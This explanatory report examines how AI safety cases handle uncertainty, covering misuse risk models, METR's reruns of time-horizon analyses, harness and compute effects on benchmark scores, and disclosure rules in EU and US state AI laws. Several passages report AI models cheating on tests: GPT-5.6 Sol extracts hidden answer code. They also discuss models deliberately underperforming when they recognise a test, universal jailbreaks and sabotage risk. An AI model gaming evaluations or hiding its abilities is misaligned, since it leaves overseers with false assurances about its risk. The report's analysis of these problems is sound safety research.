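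Clymer and colleagues rerun their model to simulate one bad event, the sudden discovery of a "universal jailbreak" (a method that gets any request past the safeguards). With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month has enough time. They published the simulation for only one set of inputs. The delay could be shorter if attempts were more common or people worked faster, and a reader would want to know how much change would bring it below one month. They also put an interactive version of the model online, so outsiders can explore it without waiting for the developer to choose the reruns.

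They say that some of the six assumptions behind the uplift model are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Their outline of the safety case lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence that the assumptions and inputs are conservative. In a real case, the developer would need to say which experts it consulted, what values they gave and how far they disagreed.

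Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs and advise caution wherever a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details. That is sound advice, but a developer has to do a sensitivity study to know whether it applies.

### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a conventional sensitivity study. It modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method.

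For each risk model, the researchers first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI. They then needed estimates of how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity tests. Nine human experts made these estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other risk models, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the parts of five experts. The researchers combined the estimates using random sampling.

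Murray and colleagues then calculated Borgonovo's delta for the four factors. This index measures how much fixing one factor changes the whole distribution of the result, on average. It is better suited to results with a few extreme values than a Sobol' index, which reduces the uncertainty to a variance. All four factors contributed to a similar degree, so learning the true value of any one would leave much of the uncertainty.

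A second calculation, using Shapley values, divided the increase in risk among the factors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made success 1.5 times as likely, the first change would account for 63 per cent of the increase in risk and the second for 37 per cent. These shares show where AI helps attackers most, but a factor with a large share is not necessarily uncertain.

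Changing who supplied the inputs gave the most informative result. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues had estimates from both humans and the language model. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Moderate disagreements grow quickly when inputs are multiplied: if three quantities are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 37 times smaller. The humans' and the language model's estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

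The other eight models rely on the language model alone, and Murray and colleagues warn that the results from these eight may be systematically too low. The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did, so a reader who saw only the simulated ranges would think the risk was better understood than it is.

The shape of a range can even change the direction of the result. In two of the nine models, attackers with the AI of late 2025 caused less expected harm than attackers without it. One reason was that the language model expected the AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. The other was that it often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as

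(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the original estimate is that 10 attacks a year is the most likely number, with a range from 1 to 100. The average is 23.5. If the most likely number with AI is 12, with a range from 8 to 16, the average is 12. The most likely number has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by almost half.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers but think comparisons between factors can help set priorities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has since applied the same method to biological weapons, using a chain of six stages. Longer chains magnify an error that every stage shares. If an analyst sets all six probabilities a fifth too high, the result is about three times the correct value.

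Models of AI-enabled risks are still rare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) describes only a small number of publications as the foundation for this work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the practice "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries.

The table compares the inputs on which each example depends with the reruns its authors published.

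| Example | Main uncertain inputs | What the authors changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goemans and colleagues | Choice of attacks and tasks, thresholds, testing effort, speed of monitoring | Nothing, since the template has no scores |
| Barrett and colleagues | Confidence in three claims and four side-claims | All seven together, to find the confidence needed for 95 per cent |
| Clymer and colleagues | Attempts, damage, success rates, time to evade safeguards | Safeguards fail suddenly |
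| Murray and colleagues | Attackers, attempts, chance of success, damage | AI capability, the source of the estimates, and each factor in turn |

### Does the engineering demand fit AI?

The best argument for requiring sensitivity studies is that they make disagreements specific. Murray and colleagues say that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, and Goemans and colleagues hoped that explicit arguments would do the same. In the invented misuse example, a critic who expects 110 attempts a year instead of 100 would still accept the conclusion, but one who expects 200 would not. The developer can then look for evidence about the number of attempts.

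A serious objection is that the gravest doubts concern scenarios missing from the model. Murray and colleagues say their approach cannot handle entirely novel AI-enabled attacks. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring to catch such attacks, but Barrett and colleagues found a difficulty with this. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers who doubt the monitoring should assess the remaining risk, which means estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can describe.

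Engineering safety cases can also overlook scenarios, as the missing shutdown valves on Wilkinson's oil platform showed. An engineer with a numerical risk limit can at least calculate how frequent an overlooked accident would have to be to exceed it, but an AI developer whose acceptance criterion has no number cannot. Overlooked scenarios are a good reason not to treat a sensitivity study as proof of safety, but a developer should still test the inputs it has.

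A sensitivity study is more necessary when failure data is missing, although the lack of data is another objection to requiring one. Attackers do not publish their failed attempts, and companies often keep quiet about successful attacks on them. In its 1992 principles, HSE singled out inputs without statistics for particular attention.

It also makes the ranges harder to choose. The US nuclear regulator asks for alternative assumptions that specialists broadly accept, and few assumptions about AI misuse would meet that standard. A developer can still calculate break-even values and collect estimates from people it did not choose. Relying on one group of estimators is risky, since estimates from two groups differed tenfold.

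Unlike a pump, an AI model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Both judgements were about the models of their time, so a developer has to make them again for each new model.

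If an AI model hides its ability in every test, every rerun shares the error and looks reassuring. A developer can still calculate how much hidden ability would matter. In the earlier example, where the AI model solves 22 tasks and the threshold is 30, the conclusion fails if the model is hiding more than about a quarter of its true ability. The evaluators can then discuss whether their checks would have caught that much hidden ability. They can also directly measure how far results move under different testing conditions.

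*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why engineering methods do not transfer easily. Engineers specify what an aircraft control system should do before they build it, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities after training. The model's behaviour also changes with its instructions and with later training, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when the supplier updates it. Any sensitivity study would therefore apply to one version in one setting. The nuclear waste repository in New Mexico had the same difficulty when a new layout reversed the effect of salt closure, but AI models can change in weeks, while repositories change over years.

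Finally, numbers can give a false impression of rigour. Goemans and colleagues rejected a numerical risk limit for this reason, and Graydon and Holloway's tests of confidence calculations support their caution. But a sensitivity study does not have to start with a numerical estimate of risk. The template's thresholds are already numbers, and a developer can vary them without claiming to know how many attacks will happen.

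When a claim has no number attached, a reviewer can suppose it is unsupported and check which other claims lose their support. Under Assurance 2.0, one unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one. By this test, nearly every claim in the cyber template would be essential. The test would not show which claims are most likely to be wrong, so it works best alongside the list of defeaters.

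### Objections to writing the case at all

Some critics think developers should not write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing them has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern resembles Leveson's about confirmation bias.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to how AI researchers have used the method. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but the Nimrod case shows that established industries fall short of it too.

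Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased, so they propose having other people challenge the safety case, first inside the company and then outside it. The two sides' biases should partly cancel out, as those of defence and prosecution lawyers do in court. For this to work, challengers need to be able to test the developer's assumptions as well as read the finished document. EPA could test the repository operator's assumptions because it could order reruns of the analysis and later do them itself. An outside reviewer who can only read an AI developer's safety case can challenge only the results that the developer chose to include.

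Feakins and colleagues criticize the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object that most AI safety cases begin when the system is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer who tests a finished model and finds no dangerous ability has given much less support for the claim that the model is safe.

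Habli and other York researchers had earlier proposed a "BIG" (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument for AI safety cases. It covers the whole system in its setting, and "grounded" refers to established safety practice. Lee and colleagues offer part of the reply to this approach. Engineers can trace an engine's behaviour to its parts, but nobody can yet do that fully for a large neural network, so AI developers have to rely more on tests.

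Feakins and colleagues also dislike proposals to turn AI safety arguments into hard standards, because safety cases belong to a goal-setting tradition that values flexibility. Demanding sensitivity studies need not conflict with that tradition, since Britain's nuclear principles have included such a demand since 1992.

Feakins and colleagues' main point is that developers should vary how a model is trained. A study of a finished AI model can vary the tests, the thresholds and the estimates of misuse, but it cannot show whether different training would have made the model safer. Their example is changing the training to limit the model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer could train small models with and without the relevant data and compare them before building the large one. It would then have to justify assuming that the large model will respond in the same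 way.

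## How far AI test results move when an assumption changes

Published AI safety cases contain few tests rerun with a changed assumption, or old results reanalysed with one, but the organisations that test AI models have produced many. They have refitted curves to old data, changed the software around a model and given it more computing power. An inability argument would rest on the same kinds of test scores, so this work shows how easily its conclusion could change.

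### Ability measured in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) clarifies that this is not how long the model can work on its own. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

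METR uses about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock, or a researcher estimates how long they would need. The model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

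In March 2026, METR's 50 per cent horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only about 70 minutes. If we extend the same curve to longer tasks, the model would succeed one time in ten on tasks of about 480 hours, although METR has no tasks that long to check this. An attacker who can retry easily may accept one success in ten, so a safety case has to justify the success rate it uses as well as the horizon.

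### METR's reruns of its own analysis

METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. The program penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. METR (2026) then tested how other reasonable choices would have changed the values. The table gives some results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model most affected because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

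| Analysis | 50 per cent horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same steepness for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and the correction together | 5 h 20 min |

The curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Failures on easy tasks distort the standard curve too easily. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks allowed a steeper curve, which reached 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

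The correction for task lengths adjusts for errors in the human times. METR calculated that only four in five of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed lengths are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizon. To estimate by how much, METR added random errors, measured how the horizon rose and extrapolated back to zero error. It warns that the result is very uncertain.

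About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the model simply did well on a handful of public AI research tasks, which shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Using only private tasks cuts the horizon by 40 per cent, and correcting the task lengths cuts it by 36 per cent. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would reduce the horizon to about 4 hours 35 minutes. It actually falls to 5 hours 20 minutes, so the interaction makes the combined reduction smaller, whereas in the valve plant it made the result worse.

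Every change in the table lowers the 50 per cent horizon. An inability argument depends on a low horizon, so a developer that used the standard figure would have been conservative. But other reasonable curves often raised the 80 per cent horizon, by up to a factor of two. A developer that set its limit on the 80 per cent horizon would have been optimistic, even with the same data and curve.

The choice of tasks moves the result more than any of these modelling choices, often by a factor of two in either direction. METR accounts for this in its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, and the results from most of the reasonable alternatives it tried fell inside those intervals. By contrast, the engineering teams' ranges in the European exercises were too narrow.

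METR did the whole study without retesting any model. It publishes its code and data through *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so outsiders can run similar analyses.

### Three answers for a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its usual software. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

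METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Suppose a safety case claims that the model cannot automate AI research because its horizon is below 50 hours, a limit invented for this example.

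| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95 per cent interval | Below 50 hours? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes, throughout the interval |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No, but the interval includes lower values |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given | No |

The conclusion that the model passes depends on a choice about scoring, which only the other two rows show. A reader who sees only 11.3 hours would conclude that the model passes with a more than fourfold margin. A careful reader would ask for the confidence interval and still accept the claim, because the interval stops at 40 hours. That interval does not cover the choice about scoring.

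The three rows show that this test cannot support a claim that the model is unable to automate AI research, although they do not show that it is able to. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. A developer could fix the bugs and repeat the tasks. It could also calculate the break-even value, which is the share of cheating attempts that would have to count as successes for the horizon to reach 50 hours. If that share were 5 per cent, the claim could not be defended. If it were 80 per cent, reviewers could read the attempts and judge whether so many were likely to reflect real ability.

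The 50-hour limit is also a problem because it is longer than any task in the suite. With a limit of 20 hours, which the tasks can test, even the first interval would include failing values. METR added much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of that update, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

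Disclosing a range can also strengthen a claim. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. To overturn the conclusion that the model falls below the invented limit, a critic would have to justify a horizon more than eight times the top of that range.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's post does not include those scores, so readers cannot vary them to see whether the conclusion would change.

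Estimates of a trend also depend on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released and got 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For its overall conclusion, METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3, which is sensible because the index behind the figure may exaggerate real progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

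### Changing the software around the model

A model takes a test through a harness, or scaffold, software that presents the task, stores what has happened so far and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for two harnesses.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

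| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter. An analyst who varied effort with the Provider Adapter alone would report that effort hardly matters. The Standard harness score falls and then rises as effort increases from none, so testing only the lowest and highest effort settings would miss the lowest score. The twelve runs cost about $359,000 in total, which is a lot for an outside reviewer but not for a company that trains such models.

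Many outlets reported the higher figure without its test conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that these outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the like-for-like improvement was about eightfold rather than thirteenfold.

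OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is a sensitivity study. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. The score rose to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI does not give a score for each change alone, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

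OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for settings that raised the score. A developer writing an inability argument has the opposite incentive, because a low score helps its case and its staff may have no reason to question it. A regulator could reasonably require the developer to test with at least the settings it uses in its own products, since attackers who get access to the model will often have those settings too.

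Other studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used a test for AI assistants, calls results from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". More capable models were no less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. A scaffold with several cooperating agents helped both a small and a large Claude model but not two leading models from other companies. A developer therefore cannot safely use a correction factor derived from another developer's model.

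*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research, reports that overall performance and bottlenecks stayed similar under different scaffolds. The evidence is thin, because the comparison covers only two tasks, and it cannot isolate the scaffold's effect, since the two commercial scaffolds ran different models. On one task, completion was 100 per cent with one commercial scaffold and 17 per cent with the other, although their performance scores were almost equal.

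### More computing power and more attempts

Testers also decide how much computing a model may use, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised this budget far above the usual level on several tests. They also calculated how the model would do if it split the larger budget between ten separate attempts and needed only one to succeed.

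| Test | Gain from a larger budget (points) | Further gain from ten attempts (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 28.3 |

HealthBench looks completely insensitive to computing power when the tester only enlarges the budget, here by a factor of about 600, but it is the most sensitive of the five when the tester allows separate attempts. HealthBench scoring differs slightly between the two columns, but not enough to explain the gap. A developer could truthfully disclose only the first column and leave reviewers with the wrong impression.

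Allowing ten attempts is a fairer test when the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether an intrusion worked, but a patient given ten different pieces of medical advice does not know which is best. In the experiments, repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether it was right, and 9 points when it did not.

The most relevant result for an inability argument about cyberattacks comes from the Institute's tests of ten models on 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do. Newer models also tend to gain more from large token budgets, so a developer that keeps the same small budget every year will underestimate its models by more each time.

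McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish the whole curve of score against computing budget. A safety case could then mark its threshold on the curve and show the budget at which the model would cross it. Their tests used one simple scaffold and only twelve FrontierMath problems, and they warn that better methods could raise the scores further.

### From a test score to a laboratory

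All these reruns concern what a model can do in a test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people do physical tasks. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

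Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small for a useful comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the low rates observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a cut of about a quarter in the chance of success to more than a doubling. Three other statistical models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring about the choice of model. But the interval is wide because so few people succeeded, and reanalysing the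 same data cannot fix that. A safety case that used 1.42 as the effect of AI help should also show its result with 2.62, the top of the interval.

Whether one result was statistically significant depended on which participants were counted. On the cell culture task, the AI group did 1.25 times as well when the analysis included everyone, a result just short of significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.28, but the result was significant. Hong and colleagues had fixed the main analysis before they knew who was in which group, so they could not choose the version they preferred afterwards.

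The interval does not cover better models or more skilled users. Participants had four hours of training and used mid-2025 models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. A trial like this also takes months, so developers cannot repeat it for every new model the way they can a computer test.

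Even this trial covered only some of the steps that lead to real harm. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate. The results therefore cannot show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

Success in tests may also carry over poorly to other kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than their test horizons suggest. METR's November update gives similar evidence for work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

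Weak test set-ups make a model look less capable than it is, while test scores can overstate how well it does real work. A developer has no reason to assume that these errors cancel out. None of these studies traces how a change in a test score affects expected harm. The cybercrime models of Murray and colleagues come closer, but they link test tasks to attacks only through estimates. Even a developer that reruns its tests carefully therefore has to state how it gets from a score to a harm, and vary the assumptions in that step.

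## What AI laws demand and what developers disclose

A developer can measure how sensitive its test results are and keep the findings private unless someone requires it to disclose them. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI and the new laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require sensitivity studies. The European code comes closest, because a developer that signs it must tell the regulator under what conditions its argument for releasing a model would fail. The three state laws mainly require developers to publish frameworks and summaries. Outside reviewers have seen much more, but only when developers agreed to show them.

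### Europe: when would the argument fail?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

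Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The report resembles a safety case. It must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable".

The developer must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but can do so in words. The European Commission accepts a score such as "moderate", or a cell on a grid such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. A developer could test such an estimate by moving it one category and checking whether the risk is still acceptable, as the operator of a simple oil platform can, but the code does not require this.

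Under the code, developers set their own acceptance criteria, usually measurable levels of capability. They must leave a safety margin that is "appropriate" and allows for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The code's examples are capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and people who get round the safeguards. These are sensible inputs to vary in a sensitivity analysis. But the code does not set the size of the margin, and a developer could use the same margin to cover all three problems, the mistake the Safety Case Forum warned nuclear operators about.

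Most usefully, the report must give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification "would no longer hold". If one of these conditions arises and materially undermines the justification, the developer must update the report. The developer may also have to update it when a model gets new tools or more computing power to work with.

The invented model solves 22 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer's threshold is 30. The code allows the developer to write that its argument fails if attackers get "much better tools", although nobody could tell when that had happened. The code also allows it to give the break-even value by writing that the argument fails if better tools or training raise the score by 36 per cent, which the AI Office could check.

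The code also makes the base case more demanding by requiring testers to be at least as good as the relevant attackers at getting the most out of a model. If those attackers have both better tools and better training data, the developer has to test with both advantages, and the model in the example then exceeds its threshold. This protects the public better than a sensitivity study that varies one advantage at a time, provided the developer has chosen the right attackers.

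### The reruns that the code does mention

One reporting duty in effect requires the developer to rerun the risk analysis. The developer has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning testers have brought out everything it can do. In the invented misuse example, the limit was 0.4 added successful attempts a year. The assistant added 0.3 with safeguards and would have added 0.8 without them. A reader who sees both figures can tell that the conclusion depends entirely on the safeguards.

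Developers must also report all test results that matter for understanding the risk and say how scores compare "across the evaluation settings". A developer that has tested its model with two harnesses therefore cannot report only the lower score, but it does not have to try a second harness in the first place. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition lists rerunning tests under different conditions and "varying individual parts of model evaluations" as examples of how to show that a test is sound. A developer may choose other ways, such as using a large enough sample.

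All of this concerns the tests. When a developer estimates actual harm from test scores, it has to explain its "uncertainties and assumptions" about how people will use the model and build it into products, but it does not have to recalculate the risk under different assumptions.

The AI Office receives the whole report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version that includes its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

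The AI Office needs staff who can judge these reports. The drafting chairs called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and said it urgently needed better ways of hiring technical experts. The European regulator Leveson described had a similar problem because its staff did not understand the designs.

### California and New York: published summaries

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities.

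The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain harmful acts by an AI model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The law sets a minimum size for the harm but no maximum probability, so a developer that reruns its analysis can compare the result only with its own thresholds.

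When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require a sensitivity study or a list of assumptions. The developer of the model that solved 22 tasks could therefore write that it had tested the model's hacking ability and found it below the threshold, without disclosing how narrow the margin was.

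California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently, and it wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but leaves the thresholds, the methods and most of the content to each developer, so two companies' summaries may be impossible to compare.

A developer that promises sensitivity studies in its framework still has a legal duty to do them, until it changes the framework and publishes its reasons. The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". If a developer published only the lowest of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as proof of inability, a prosecutor could argue that this was misleading. The developer could reply that the figure came from METR's normal scoring, and the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

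The bill was once stricter. To address opposition, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California Legislature analysis. They also stopped requiring developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers now send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

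New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes much the same approach. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois. The New York act also requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but does not require them to rerun their analyses with different assumptions.

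### Illinois: an auditor from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent. The Illinois Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

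The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings.

The auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require, and does not have to decide whether the model is safe. If a developer sets its hacking threshold at 60 tasks when most experts would choose 30, and then tests and reports as promised, the auditor can truthfully find that it complied. The required section of the Act does not call for a sensitivity study, so an auditor has no reason to look for one unless the framework mentions it. A developer could easily make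 its sensitivity studies checkable by promising in its framework to rerun stated assumptions, because the auditor could then check that it did so.

In Illinois, within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The auditor sees everything, but the officials who enforce the law may have to rely on the redacted copy. Under the European code, the regulator gets the full document.

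The table compares the rules on the seven points that make a requirement for sensitivity studies checkable. New York's and California's laws are similar enough to share a column.

| | EU code | California and New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Uncertainties in risk sources, assessments and safeguards | Open | Open |
| Ranges | Open, though testers must match relevant attackers | Open | Open |
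| Joint changes | Open | Open | Open |
| Other models | "State of the art" methods; varied tests as an example | Open | Open |
| Result and limit | Each risk and the overall risk, against the developer's criteria | Developer's own thresholds | Developer's own thresholds |
| Crossing the limit | No release until the developer finds the risk acceptable | Whatever the framework says | Whatever the framework says, with an audit |
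| Who sees the analysis | AI Office in full, public in summary | Mostly public summaries | Auditor in full, state and public with redactions |

The European entry on crossing the limit applies to the developer's overall finding, so it is less strict than it looks. A developer whose rerun crosses a threshold can still find the risk acceptable if it decides the rerun was too pessimistic.

### What METR asked Anthropic

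Anthropic has gone beyond these rules by letting METR review several of its risk arguments. In a pilot, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's case that the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

"Very low" is not a number, so nobody can calculate how close the result is to a limit. But Anthropic also said which future models the assessment would cover, which tells readers what kind of change would require a new argument.

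METR read Anthropic's drafts with and without redactions. It followed up on the arguments in them and obtained more unpublished evidence, some in writing and some in conversation. Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk, but a later reviewer would find it hard to check the evidence METR received only in conversation.

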